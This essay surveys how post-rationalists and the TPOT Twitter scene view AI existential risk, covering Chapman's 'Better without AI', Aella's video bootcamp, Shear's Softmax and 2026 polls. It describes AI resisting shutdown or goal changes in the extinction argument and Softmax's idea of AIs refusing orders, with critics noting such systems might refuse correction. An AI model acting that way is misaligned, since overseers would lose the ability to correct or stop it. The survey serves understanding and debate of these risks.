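# Attitudes toward AI existential risk among post-rationalists and in the Twitter scene called TPOT

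## What post-rationalism, metarationality and TPOT are

Post-rationalism is a loose outlook among writers and social-media users who know the rationalist community well, often because they used to belong to it, and who find it too narrow about meaning, emotion, ritual and intuition. Many of them met on Twitter (now X), in a network of accounts jokingly called TPOT, short for "this part of Twitter". Rationalists made a cause of AI existential risk, the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Post-rationalists disagree widely about that risk. Some fear extinction as much as any rationalist does. Others object to today's AI for unrelated reasons, are tired of the subject, or feel cheerful about the technology. Nobody has counted how many hold each view, so claims about the scene's opinions rest on particular essays, interviews and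 posts.

### The rationalists and the extinction argument

The rationalists are a community that grew out of blogs and has little to do with the philosophical school of that name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, wrote alongside the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias from 2006. By 2009 he had moved to his own site, LessWrong, where readers studied the ways people fool themselves and tried to reason better. Some of those readers founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in Berkeley in 2012 to teach the techniques. In 2013 a psychiatrist writing as Scott Alexander started another central blog, Slate Star Codex. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, developed alongside the rationalist community and shared many of the same people. Yudkowsky's main interest throughout was AI. The writer Tara Isabella Burton reports in *Rational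 Magic* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that his best recruiting tool was a Harry Potter fan novel of nearly 700,000 words.

In the extinction argument, AI systems keep getting more capable and nothing obvious stops them at the human level, so sooner or later there may be a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Nobody knows how to give such a system exactly the goals people would want it to have, so it would probably pursue something else. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. Even without hating anyone, the system would therefore have reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals, and it would succeed because it plans better than they do. People usually make a dangerous technology safe by correcting it after it goes wrong, but here they would not get the chance. Believers and critics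 both call this outcome "doom", and a person's probability for it is their "p(doom)". Every step of the argument has critics, but rejecting one step does not show that AI is safe, since a system with no goals of its own can still do a great deal of damage.

### What the post-rationalists found missing

Burton interviewed people who had been part of this world and came to want something else. They felt that a life built around measurable goals, such as malaria nets delivered or extinction risk reduced, left out the parts of living well that nobody can measure. One former senior employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism remembered the job as the most exciting period of his career, but also thought the movement had made people colourless and fitted them into "a slightly soulless bureaucracy of good-doing". Tyler Alterman, the Centre's former director of growth, compared his time there to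 a vitamin deficiency. Leah Libresco Sargeant, a former CFAR employee who became a Catholic, told Burton that rationalists used a similar metaphor. When one of them felt drawn to something irrational, they spoke of "pica", the compulsion to eat dirt that can signal a missing nutrient.

People took up various practices instead. Burton mentions meditation, Tarot, Vajrayana Buddhism, made-to-order secular rituals and "shadow work", a kind of self-examination somewhere between therapy and religion. The break with the rationalists was less clean than the prefix "post" implies, because rationalists had already begun to dabble in such practices. Burton went to a rationalist meetup in 2018 that included a talk on Tarot, and to a "Secular Solstice" in New York with a candle ceremony about death and the non-existence of God. She is rather sceptical of where the post-rationalists have ended up, arguing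 that they value a religious practice for what it does for the practitioner and mostly leave aside whether its claims are true.

AI comes up in these interviews mainly as one of the things that crowded out the rest of life. None of the people Burton quotes says that the extinction argument is wrong. They object to how much of life it took up, which they could do even if they accepted every step of the argument. So we can infer very little about whether someone expects AI to kill everybody from the fact that they left the rationalists.

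Burton lists three bloggers as the scene's leading writers. Venkatesh Rao ran the blog Ribbonfarm. Sarah Perry also wrote for it, and coined a maxim that an interesting mistake is better than a boring truth. David Chapman writes a website called Meaningness. Around them Burton places a rowdier group of pseudonymous Twitter accounts, including eigenrobot, with 43,000 followers at the time, and Zero H. P. Lovecraft, with 98,000, who rejects the post-rationalist label although many post-rationalists follow the account. Some of these accounts mix earnest reflection with deliberate nonsense, sometimes in the same post, which makes it hard to cite a tweet as evidence of what its writer believes.

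### Three labels

Metarationality is Chapman's term for an intellectual position. In *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, a chapter of an online book, he reserves "rationality" for formal, systematic methods that someone could print as rules and follow consciously, and he calls ordinary good sense "reasonableness". Metarationality is informal reasoning about how to use the two together in a particular situation. For example, an engineer can compute the load on a beam from a formula, but has to judge separately whether the formula suits an old, damp beam that somebody repaired badly in the 1970s.

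Chapman thinks formal methods are hugely valuable and recommends using them often, but he rejects the belief that they are enough, or that some fixed criterion or master method guarantees the right answer. Formal systems need sharp categories, but the everyday world mostly has vague ones, a property he calls nebulosity. People often fault rationalism for ignoring beauty, emotion and spirituality. Chapman writes that his book neither agrees nor disagrees with them, because it tries to show that rationalism fails technically, on its own terms. He mentions in *About my sites* that he did a PhD in artificial intelligence at MIT, which fits this technical approach.

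Post-rationalism, by contrast, is an outlook, and one of its main concerns is rationalists' neglect of feeling, ritual and the body. Gordon Seidoh Worley rejects this distinction. In his talk *A Short History of Postrationality*, he says that post-rationality and metarationality are basically the same thing and have two names for historical reasons. He thinks he introduced the word "postrationality" to a circle of friends that formed in Berkeley around 2014 or 2015. The friends had noticed that people they knew went through CFAR's training and still did not achieve what they wanted in life. They read Robert Kegan's psychology of adult development, a book on improvised theatre, Chapman's website and Ribbonfarm, and concluded that rationalists were not integrating their ideas into their lives. Worley regretted the word almost immediately, because people who had never learned to reason formally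 could use it as an excuse.

The distinction between the two terms still matters for AI, because Chapman has written a book against the current direction of AI, and readers who expect it to appeal to intuition or enchantment will misread it.

Insiders asked to define post-rationalism tend to joke. In *a postrationalist syllabus*, eigenrobot begins by saying that it "does not, has not, and never will exist", then gives a reading list for it that ranks Perry as the most important writer and Chapman as second in influence. A more helpful passage describes an attempt to keep the best of rationalism, drop the worst, and go home to ordinary people and see them properly for the first time. Scott Alexander, writing from the rationalist side in February 2024, described post-rationalists as people vaguely inspired by rationalist writing who find its emphasis on facts boring and want more friendship,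 creativity, intuition and "vibes" (reproduced in Scene Wiki's *postrationalists*).

TPOT is a social network with no doctrine or membership. Know Your Meme's *Postrat-tpot* describes it as an unorganised group of accounts that follow one another, and dates its growth to roughly the start of the coronavirus pandemic. A participant's handbook from July 2022, christineist's *Christine's Guide to (one of many) TPOT(s)*, tells newcomers to follow people who discuss things they like, reply in a friendly way, post jokes, and let acquaintances build up over time. The guide says the scene is open to anyone, but warns that it contains clashing subcultures and people who hate each other. Since spring 2022, some participants have also met in person at gatherings called Vibecamp. The closest thing to a membership list is Alterman's *Orange TPOT*, a directory meant to help the scene survive changes to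 Twitter's algorithm. It invites anyone he missed to add themselves if they have taken part for about a year.

TPOT has no formal membership, so people disagree about who belongs. Know Your Meme's user-submitted entry lists Rao among the scene's prominent people, but Rao disagrees in the preface to a collection of his tweets. He writes that a "postrat Twitter" formed around Perry in the mid-2010s, that TPOT partly descended from it, and that people later added Ribbonfarm, somewhat awkwardly, to TPOT's founding story. He says he had many friends in the scene but never saw himself as part of it, because he was a generation older and "politically a world away". His views are still relevant here because post-rationalists read him. The scene has also changed since Burton described it. Worley now considers it splintered and too big to be one thing.

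AI risk is a familiar topic in TPOT. In October 2024 christineist compiled *tpot lore & canon*, a long list of the scene's shared references, with a warning that it does not represent everyone. The list includes "X risk", dating discourse, the network state, Yudkowsky, the rationalists, effective altruism, Chapman, Rao and the pseudonymous account roon. This is evidence that people in the scene have heard of AI risk, but not of what they think about it.

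### How ordinary the worry had become by late 2026

The debate that Burton's interviewees walked away from in 2023 belonged largely to a subculture, but by the autumn of 2026 it had reached the general public. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30 after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. It also found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Earlier the same month, about two-thirds of respondents in another poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

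Many people outside the subculture already worried about AI ending humanity in 2023, and since then concern has grown among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern among liberals at 42% in 2023 and 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The wording of the question also matters a good deal. When another YouGov survey, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and personal privacy*, asked about "a technology" ending the human race without singling out AI, only 41% were concerned. The figure was 43% among people who had worked in the technology industry, so experience in the industry seems to make little difference.

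None of these pollsters sampled post-rationalists, so the figures don't measure their attitudes, but they do help interpret them. A TPOT regular who said in 2026 that AI might end humanity was expressing a common American worry that need not have come from LessWrong. One who dismissed the idea was disagreeing with many people besides the rationalists.

### Likelihood, feeling and action

The word "concerned" is ambiguous in a poll. A respondent who picks "very concerned" may think extinction likely, or may think it improbable but too awful to ignore. How likely a catastrophe is, how one should feel about it and what one should do are separate questions, but people often confuse them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023 and asked separately about the chance of extinction within 10 and within 50 years, about worry, and about a pause on some AI research.

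Worry about AI and support for particular AI policies don't always go together. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by Engagious, a consultancy that tests political messages, found that people supported six different AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. In the Quinnipiac poll, most people were worried, but only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred that companies slow down.

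The same confusion makes some disagreements among post-rationalists look sharper than they are. Those who say that AI may kill everyone are making a claim about likelihood. So is Rao, on the opposite side, when he writes in his preface that AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities) is "conceptual nonsense". But roon's advice not to be anxious about how soon powerful AI will arrive is about feeling, and a person could follow it at any p(doom). Doom fatigue, or weariness with the subject, can also set in without any change in belief. Chapman wants action against current AI, and his case for it doesn't depend on superintelligence. His fears include a "moderate apocalypse", a disaster short of extinction but worse than one that kills a few million people. Other people are hopeful about AI because of mood, taste or trust in particular people.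 They often make no forecast, and it is hard to know what evidence would count against their hope.

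## People in the scene who say AI may kill everyone

Some people in TPOT take the risk of extinction seriously enough to discuss it at Vibecamp, where the activities included facilitated discussions of AI existential risk, grappling classes, a craft station and late-night rituals that mattiasinspace, in *Why Vibecamp*, calls vaguely neo-pagan. Shen, in *157*, a newsletter issue about the second Vibecamp, writes that the people there might identify as post-rationalist, gamer, furry or "AI enthusiast/doomer", among other things. Because the last label combines enthusiasts and doomers, it doesn't show how many attendees were afraid of AI.

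Two well-known people, the writer Aella and the technology entrepreneur Emmett Shear, have said publicly how worried they are about AI. Aella has the firmer connection with the scene: Know Your Meme names her among TPOT's prominent people, and christineist's list of the scene's shared references includes "Aella polls" and "Aella's showering arc". Shear is on that list only because he became head of OpenAI, which suggests that people in the scene followed his career but not that he took part in the scene himself.

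### Aella

Aella, who writes the blog Knowingless, is a sex worker and amateur data scientist with strong ties to the rationalists. Citarella introduces her as a member of LessWrong in the podcast episode *Doomscroll 26*, and Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you'd defile a cow* calls her a rationalist Twitter personality. She may never have left the rationalists, so her fear of AI is poor evidence of what people who have left think about it.

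Grimes rates her worry about AI at nine out of ten, according to *Grimes, AI Doom, and a Berkeley Residency* (2026), a commentary by the agency Winsome Marketing on an interview with her. This is a rating of worry, not an estimate of the probability of doom.

Her remarks about her own life are more informative. She says she isn't saving for retirement, is taking more drugs, and has "done a lot of grieving in advance". Someone who expected AI to make everybody rich might not save for retirement either, but would have nothing to grieve over. Her remarks suggest she thinks a catastrophe is likely and fairly near, though they include no probability or date.

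Her reason is mostly about who controls AI. She compares it to nuclear weapons in the hands of a few companies, whose people are "very personally incentivized to not believe that it is a threat". This is an argument about why nobody will stop in time. It relies on the extinction argument to establish the danger, so it would have much less force for anyone who rejects that argument.

Aella responded by recruiting people who make videos. She and Ronny Fernandez set up Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long bootcamp in Berkeley in July 2026. They planned to give up to 100 content creators free housing and food in return for daily short posts about AI risk, and nearly 60 came, according to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*. Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes signed up as mentors. Aella said she wanted the videos to produce action and not just anxiety. She hoped that viewers would call their political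 representatives, and that politicians would learn that the public sees a threat and wants it taken seriously.

The announcement made some people angry. In *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, Clarke quotes the investor Marc Andreessen calling the inner circle of AI doomerism "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Beff Jezos and champions faster AI development, called the project evil. Some of the funding was public knowledge. The organisers wanted $800,000 and had raised about 60% of it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Winsome Marketing's writer doubted that the videos would change anything at the AI companies but thought Aella was sincere.

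The same writer claimed that conventional campaigning about AI safety had produced almost no mass awareness, which is hard to reconcile with the number of Americans YouGov had already found to be worried in 2023. The public may need less persuading than Aella assumes in her plan. Getting worried people to telephone a politician is a different problem. Short videos might help with that, but view counts wouldn't show whether they had led to more calls.

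### Emmett Shear

Shear co-founded the video site Justin.tv and ran its offshoot Twitch until March 2023. In a podcast interview that circulated later that year, he put his p(doom), the probability of a catastrophe such as human extinction from AI, at between 5 and 50 percent. With a range that wide, he was close to saying he didn't know. Even the low end, one in twenty, is a risk most people would find intolerable in any other technology.

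In November 2023 Shear briefly had a chance to act on his fears at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and two days later named Shear as interim replacement. Two days after that, the parties agreed to bring Altman back. News reports said Shear had threatened to resign unless the board could produce evidence to support Altman's removal. Shear hardly had time to change anything, so the episode is little evidence of what someone with his fears would do as head of an AI company.

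In March 2025 Shear started a company, Softmax, with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. Softmax works on alignment, which usually means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people would want them to pursue. Its mission statement, *scaling alignment*, gives no probability of doom, but it describes a danger close to the one in the extinction argument, that of powerful digital agents that don't share our goals by default. Shear later discussed alignment and coordination with Alex Stokes of the Ethereum Foundation in Devcon's *Bridge Atlas*.

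### Caring about the group instead of obeying

Most AI companies try to make a system follow somebody's intentions or a set of rules. Softmax calls this hierarchical alignment, because one party controls the other. It fails when the rules or the people in charge are wrong, and the smarter the AI is, the more often its judgment will be better than theirs. Softmax calls the approach a "deceptive trap" because control works best when the AI is weak and little control is needed, then gets less effective as the AI gets stronger.

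Softmax instead proposes "organic alignment", in which members of a group depend on one another and come to share the goal of the group's flourishing. Its favourite example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different jobs but both serve the health of the organism, and together form a new individual with its own goals. People do something similar in families, guilds and nations. Softmax wants AI systems to join human groups as members who care how the others are doing.

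If someone at a hospital mistakenly orders a harmful dose for a patient, an AI that only obeys will give it, while one that shares the staff's aim of making patients well will query the order, as a good nurse would. But the same independence is dangerous if the AI is the one making the mistake. A system that may refuse orders for the good of the group may also refuse to let people correct it, which is the danger described in the extinction argument.

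Softmax hopes to get there through simulation. Its researchers put many AI agents into simple game-like worlds and train them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The first aim is for agents to align with one another in small groups. Each successful group would then act as a single, more capable agent and learn to get on with other groups. The researchers would repeat this at larger and larger scales until the agents could form the same sort of relationship with humans. Learning in these worlds is difficult because each agent's role keeps shifting as the others learn. Softmax thinks coping with this will take a learning process as powerful as evolution or culture.

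The main objection comes from a LessWrong post, *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*, whose writer also questioned Shear on Twitter. An agent might cooperate because it has come to care about the others, or because cooperation currently gets it what it wants. Both kinds of agent behave well in a simulation that rewards cooperation, and they start to behave differently only when betrayal becomes more rewarding. The writer could not see why Softmax's method would be more reliable than ordinary alignment training at producing agents that care about the others.

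Shear's comments partly answer this. He says that for an agent inside a "shared attractor basin", getting smarter makes it easier to stay aligned. An attractor basin is like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. But this only helps if the agent is already in the basin, which is the point in dispute. The LessWrong writer adds that conventional alignment researchers are also looking for such a basin, so Softmax has no special advantage in having one in mind.

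Shear admits that under his approach every agent has to keep aligning itself, and any step can go wrong. He compares failures of organic alignment to cancer and failures of hierarchical alignment to coups. In his view, an AI that tries to grow without limit and take charge of everything has already turned cancerous, and the group needs something like an immune system to deal with it. His critic objected that if attacking is much easier than defending, the immune system will give people a false sense of security. This worry seems fair, since many people die of cancer despite having immune systems.

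The analogy with biology has other weaknesses. The LessWrong writer points out that evolution can't design anything from the top down, so its reliance on cooperation between cells doesn't show that top-down design would fail. Cells also have a reason to cooperate that an AI would lack. The cells of one body carry almost the same genes, and most of them can pass those genes on only if the body reproduces.

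Mutual dependence may be the hardest condition to meet. Softmax's account of organic alignment begins with groups whose members need each other. People will probably depend heavily on advanced AI, but it is unclear why a system that outdoes them at nearly everything would keep needing them. Shear could answer that an agent that has come to care about a group keeps caring once it can manage alone, as grown children often do with their parents. Whether an AI would do the same depends again on whether its cooperation is deep or shallow.

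### Fernando Borretti's change of mind

In *The Education of a Doomer*, Fernando Borretti (2026), a programmer who writes online, explains how he went from being excited about AI to being extremely concerned. A fear that people will stop being needed recurs throughout the essay. He published it on 8 September, the day that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, posted a warning that drew over 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Borretti doesn't mention post-rationalism, so he is useful here only as a comparison. He gives no p(doom), but he sets out what he used to believe and why he stopped, which few people do.

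He used to assume that there would still be something for him to do after AGI, because machines have taken over nearly all the jobs that people did in 1790 and we are richer and healthier for it. He now thinks that a machine which is smarter, faster and cheaper than people at everything might leave them nothing to do but live on a universal basic income. He enjoyed being out of work, so the leisure doesn't bother him, but the loss of political power does. Factory workers can sabotage machines and lorry drivers can halt deliveries, which gives them some hold over their rulers. A state that didn't need its people's labour would have less reason to pay them anything, and if AI also fought its wars, the state could repress them as much as it liked.

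Borretti had hoped alignment would be an ordinary engineering problem that people would solve by experiment. Early chatbots encouraged him because they seemed very human, could discuss morality sensibly, and were too weak to do much harm when they failed. He changed his mind after reinforcement learning became the main way to improve AI models, from about 2024. He thinks systems trained for reward behave just as Yudkowsky said they would, and that they have become more capable, harder to understand and more often misaligned. This part of the essay bears most directly on the extinction argument, but it is among the most thinly supported. Borretti says serious incidents are more common but doesn't list any or give a rate, and one would expect more incidents anyway as more people gave AI more work.

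Borretti spends longer on whether people will want to stay in control. He once assumed they would. One argument against this is that companies and countries that hand more decisions to AI will beat those that don't, so everyone feels pressure to hand over more. Borretti finds this easy to believe, but he has come to accept a stronger claim, that AI may become so knowledgeable, likeable and moral that people willingly give it power because they think it will do a better job, and that they may be right.

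Borretti's evidence is small things that have slowly built up. He read a paper arguing against the use of language models in mathematics and reviewed a book about life after AGI, and found that AI had written both. He thinks writing is most of thinking, though people tell themselves that the ideas are theirs and the machine only does the writing. Programmers who used to discuss compilers and type systems now discuss prompts, and they no longer build the skill that came from writing code themselves. People consult ChatGPT before major decisions, and in online arguments they post screenshots of its answers without caring whether the answers are right.

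These observations show that people readily hand over tasks, sometimes including ones they ought to value. They are weaker evidence that people would hand over power permanently. Someone who lets a chatbot write an essay can write the next one themselves, but a government that had given AI control of its army might be unable to take it back. The habit of handing over tasks could still matter, because people who have stopped practising a skill will have trouble checking the work of the machine that took it over.

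Borretti was born in 1994 and grew up reading about nanotechnology and interstellar travel at a time when real progress seemed limited to thinner screens. He says he was originally optimistic because AI was the first thing that made that future feel close. This part of his thinking hasn't really changed, he says, and he ends the essay by asking what there would have been to look forward to in 2026 if GPT-3, an early large language model, hadn't worked.

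Borretti treats two possible results of handing power to AI systems as reasons for alarm. If the systems are misaligned, everyone may die. If they really are wiser than we are, we may live comfortably without running our own affairs. People disagree about whether the second outcome would count as ruining humanity's prospects, and someone who cared only about survival would find it much less alarming than the first.

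### What sets them apart from rationalists

Neither Aella nor Shear stands out for an unusual estimate. Aella gives none in the interview that Winsome Marketing describes, and Shear's range is wide enough to cover quite different views about AI. His range is lower than the near-certainty Yudkowsky is known for, but many rationalists are also less certain than Yudkowsky.

Aella differs more in tone. Transformer describes the bootcamp as an attempt to bring fun and sex appeal to AI safety. It took place at Lighthaven, a converted hotel that rationalists use as a clubhouse. Women are usually scarce there, but the reporter found it full of women who would have fitted in with Kylie Jenner. Gazetteer SF reports that the last question on the application form was whether applicants would prefer a live or a dead cow if they had to have sex with one. This mixture of earnestness and nonsense is familiar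 from TPOT. But rationalists had used entertainment before, as Yudkowsky did with the Harry Potter novel, and they provided this project's venue, a mentor and some of its money. Many rationalists also share its political aim of getting voters to press their representatives about the danger.

Shear's remedy is more unusual. Softmax's collaborators include the biologist Michael Levin and Ken Wilber, a writer who tries to unite psychology and spirituality, so the company has some of the breadth of interest that post-rationalists like. One LessWrong commenter called Shear's idea the alignment approach they were most optimistic about, while another thought he had been distracted by the beauty of multicellular life.

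Shear's remedy also puts him at odds with people who want to slow AI down, and with David Chapman, who opposes the current technology outright. Softmax plans to build steadily more capable agents and calls this "capabilities growth that leads with organic alignment the whole way". The LessWrong writer worried that the work might mainly advance capabilities, in which case Softmax would have trained powerful agents that cooperate only as long as it suits them.

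## David Chapman's case that current AI is dangerous without becoming a mind

David Chapman opposes current AI for reasons that don't depend on its becoming smarter than people. In *Better without AI* (2023), which appeared on the web and then in paperback that December, he argues that recent and near-future systems could cause disasters as bad as the worst wars and oppressions in history. The book recommends seven kinds of action. Chapman makes the case for acting in the first two chapters, one on what exactly people fear about future AI and the other on AI that already exists.

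### The argument for shutting AI down

Chapman starts from the premise that we don't know how AI systems work, what they can do or what wider effects they will have, and that they seem startlingly powerful. Engineers know how they train a system but usually can't explain why it gives one answer and not another. The premise has held up fairly well. Borretti, writing three years later, thought AI models had become harder to understand as they improved.

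People who lack a theory of what AI will do tell stories about it, called scenarios. By Chapman's count, they have produced a few dozen reasonably detailed and plausible scenarios that end badly, and none that ends well. He concludes that we should shut AI down unless we can find a specific path to a good outcome and gain some confidence in taking it. His argument requires only that nobody has a believable plan for avoiding catastrophe, not that catastrophe is likely, so it puts the burden of proof on people who want to continue.

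When someone posted the book's introduction on LessWrong, one reader rejected the claim that there were no good scenarios. The reader's main hope was the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that any good learner will divide the world into much the same concepts. If it is true, an AI would develop concepts such as "person" or "harm" that are close to ours, which would make it easier to get the AI to respect them. Chapman could reply that this is a reason for hope but not yet a path to a good outcome. The reader said only that the hypothesis could be true, and an AI that understood harm might still cause it.

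The same reader made a better point about the count. LessWrong attracts people who already believe that AI will arrive soon and change everything, so they have naturally thought of many ways for it to go wrong. The reader added that predicted catastrophes rarely happen. This is only limited reassurance, because people sometimes prevent a disaster after somebody predicts it, and nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction.

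Chapman's rule would also have stopped some technologies that turned out well, such as electricity. Nobody in the 1880s had a specific, trustworthy path to a good future with it. He could answer that electricity was never likely to wreck a civilisation, but then the rule applies to AI only if AI could wreck one.

### Power instead of minds

Most apocalyptic stories feature a future AI that differs in kind from what we have now. Chapman complains that no one can explain clearly what would make it so much more dangerous than current AI. Many people feel that a machine would need some special mental feature, such as self-awareness, to be truly intelligent, but he replies that we have no coherent account of what that feature is or what it contributes to intelligent action. He suggests treating mental qualities as depending on the observer, which makes them mostly irrelevant to risk.

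Agency, the capacity to act on goals, is harder to set aside because the extinction argument relies on it. Chapman thinks agency is nebulous and that a disaster story stays frightening without "real" agency, whereas some sceptics say there is nothing to fear because machines can't have real goals. The audiobook's notes link to a video of white blood cells that look as if they have agency. A white blood cell can destroy a bacterium whether or not it has a goal as a person does. Chapman also warns that people who look only for human-like agency will overlook AI that does similar harm in inhuman ways, a point that one LessWrong reader found especially useful.

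Chapman thinks the real problem is power, and that superintelligence "should scare us only insofar as it grants superpowers". In his view, writers on AI risk usually assume that it would grant them without examining which ones or how. They often argue that we are more powerful than chimpanzees because we are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than us would be unimaginably more powerful than we are. Chapman objects that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that made a big difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and he thinks an increase in innate intelligence almost certainly didn't cause the industrial revolution.

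This history shows that intelligence isn't enough for power, but it may still be necessary, since chimpanzees have had just as long and have accumulated very little. An AI would also start from the point human culture has reached. It could learn from the whole written record of science, and its copies could share their discoveries, so a process that took humans thousands of years might take machines much less time.

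Chapman suggests looking instead for new, large and unchecked pools of power, which he considers dangerous whoever ends up using them. For example, he argues that nearly all computer systems are insecure because their owners have little incentive to protect them. In many doom stories an AI gains power by breaking into computers, but a government or a criminal gang could exploit the same weakness. Fixing it would reduce the danger from all three, whether or not a machine can have intentions.

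This is close to how people think about computer security, and the security expert Bruce Schneier recommended Chapman to his readers in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023). Schneier himself worried about AI and robots that affect the physical world directly and are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one flaw lets an attacker into every system of the same type. But he was less worried about timing than Chapman, and expected to see new security risks coming long before they arrived.

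People who worry about misaligned AI have noticed the same overlap. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours says that some of the dynamics that could let misaligned AI seize power could also let the humans who control AI do so. Whoever succeeded would probably use AI to stay in charge, so the harm could last a very long time. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further and treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power, the "Digital Gorilla", alongside the usual three of people, state and enterprises. Chapman doesn't have to decide whether an AI or its owner holds the power, which helps people trying to reduce that power more than people trying to work out whom to hold responsible.

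In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) asks why we should be troubled when people exercise power through AI, since power is everywhere and isn't necessarily bad. Hospitals and tax offices have great power over people, and most of us would rather keep them. The important word in Chapman's argument is therefore "unchecked". Patients can complain, sue or go to another hospital, but the institutions that let them do so took a long time to build. When a kind of power is new, there has usually been no time to build similar institutions.

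Guarding against particular powers is difficult mainly because somebody has to think of them first. A system much cleverer than its designers might find one that nobody had listed, which is one reason many rationalists study how to give AI the right goals as well as how to limit its opportunities. A LessWrong reviewer thought Chapman dismissed this theoretical work too quickly as abstract and unconcerned with plausibility. The reviewer wrote that the dismissal helped Chapman win over readers who distrust long deductive arguments, but that it distorted the facts.

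The reviewer shared some of Chapman's doubts. Chapman describes a scenario in which an AI rapidly improves itself, solves physics in seconds and kills everyone with nanomachines, and the reviewer agreed that it requires too many leaps. The usual defence is that nanomachines are only one example of what such an AI might use. The best alternative the reviewer had heard of was an extremely dangerous virus, which they thought could cause mass suffering but probably not extinction.

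Developments since 2023 partly support Chapman's view. Much as he would have expected, people were alarmed about rogue AI agents by 2026 without having agreed on whether machines have real goals. But if Borretti is right that systems trained for reward now behave as Yudkowsky predicted, then theorists who worried about what an AI would pursue were more practical than Chapman allowed.

### Disasters between unfairness and extinction

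Chapman thinks there is a large gap between the dangers studied in AI ethics and those studied in AI safety. AI ethics researchers study how states and powerful companies use current technology to sort individuals unfairly, especially where this repeats old patterns of discrimination, while AI safety researchers study hypothetical future technology that could kill everyone. Chapman thinks it is a mistake to dismiss the first concern as insignificant or the second as improbable. But he wants to draw attention to the dangers in between, which he expects to be worse than those in AI ethics and more likely than those in AI safety.

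Chapman calls these "moderate apocalypses", and has in mind the dictatorships, genocides and world wars of the twentieth century. He accepts that they might end in human extinction, but considers this less likely.

One LessWrong reader basically agreed with the premise but wasn't sure that disasters of this size were more likely than very good or very bad outcomes. Chapman has a reasonable case that they are. They require only technology we already have, and people have caused comparable disasters several times without AI. But if AI becomes far more capable than people, it may either solve most of our problems or wipe us out, with little chance of anything in between. If it stays fairly weak, we may adapt to it as we adapted to television. Moderate apocalypses are most likely if AI becomes strong enough to break institutions but not to replace them.

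Chapman gives readers little help in judging how likely these disasters are. One commenter in *Moderate apocalypses*, a MetaFilter discussion that chavenet started in 2025, complained that Chapman dismisses the work of thinking through their likelihood and so overrates some harebrained theories. Chapman also calls it futile to predict when dangerous AI will arrive, because nobody has a coherent description of what is supposed to arrive. He would rather people anticipate possible harms in as much detail as they can.

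Added detail makes a story easier to act on but less likely to come true exactly as told. A later scenario about mediocre AI, *slopworld 2035*, is more open about this than Chapman is. In it, a corporation buys an architecture firm and announces that it will replace 99% of the architects with chatbots. The piece calls its scenario very unlikely, but still clearly more likely than the typical doomsday story. Chapman could say the same of his own scenarios, since a class of disasters can be fairly likely even when each particular story isn't. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would still want rough odds for the class.

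He also wrote that others had mostly neglected such disasters, which is less true now than in 2023. Some AI safety researchers have since argued that small improvements in AI could weaken human influence without a sudden takeover. Like Borretti, they fear what happens when a state no longer needs its people's labour, and they expect people to lose influence over the economy and culture in a similar way. These losses could reinforce one another, for instance if businesses that no longer needed workers used their wealth to shape the culture.

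### How engagement could wreck a society

Chapman opens his second chapter by arguing that AI poses apocalyptic risks even if nobody develops it further. His main suspects are recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos and advertisements each person sees. He calls one of them Mooglebook, a blend of real companies' names. Spelled out as a chain of causes, the disaster goes roughly like this:

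1. A company trains a recommender to increase engagement, meaning clicks, replies and time spent on the site. The system learns from experience what keeps people there.
2. Anger and group loyalty often work well. People who write posts notice what finds an audience and produce more of it, so the recommender has in effect recruited them as unpaid staff.
3. Opinions that hold attention spread together and harden into new ideologies that nobody designed.
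4. Politicians, journalists and officials need the same audience. They adopt the new ideologies or fight them, and either way neglect the ordinary work of their institutions.
5. The institutions lose trust and competence until they can't settle a dispute or manage an emergency. Dictatorship, civil conflict or war may follow.

Suppose a county has to replace an old water-treatment plant. An engineer's explanation of the options is dull, so the recommender system shows it to hardly anyone. A post accusing the engineer of poisoning children reaches far more people, and opposing the new plant soon becomes part of some people's identity. Candidates for the county board take sides, the engineer resigns, and the old plant fails two years later. Nobody at the company running the recommender had heard of the county. Chapman fears the same thing happening to parliaments, universities and public health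 agencies at once.

Text generators could speed this up by writing new posts for every reader, whereas a recommender on its own can only choose among posts people have written. In one of Chapman's scenarios, as the LessWrong reviewer summarised it, generators optimised for engagement provoke people into political activism that ends in world war. The reviewer thought this needed only a mild extrapolation from what AI could already do. The audiobook's notes on this part of the book mention Scott Alexander's short story *Sort By Controversial*, in which programmers build a system that writes statements so divisive that readers turn on one another.

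Another LessWrong reader thought one of the scenarios absurd, then learned in the next chapter that Chapman had meant it to be. The reader came to take "Mooglebook AI doom" considerably more seriously but was not fully convinced.

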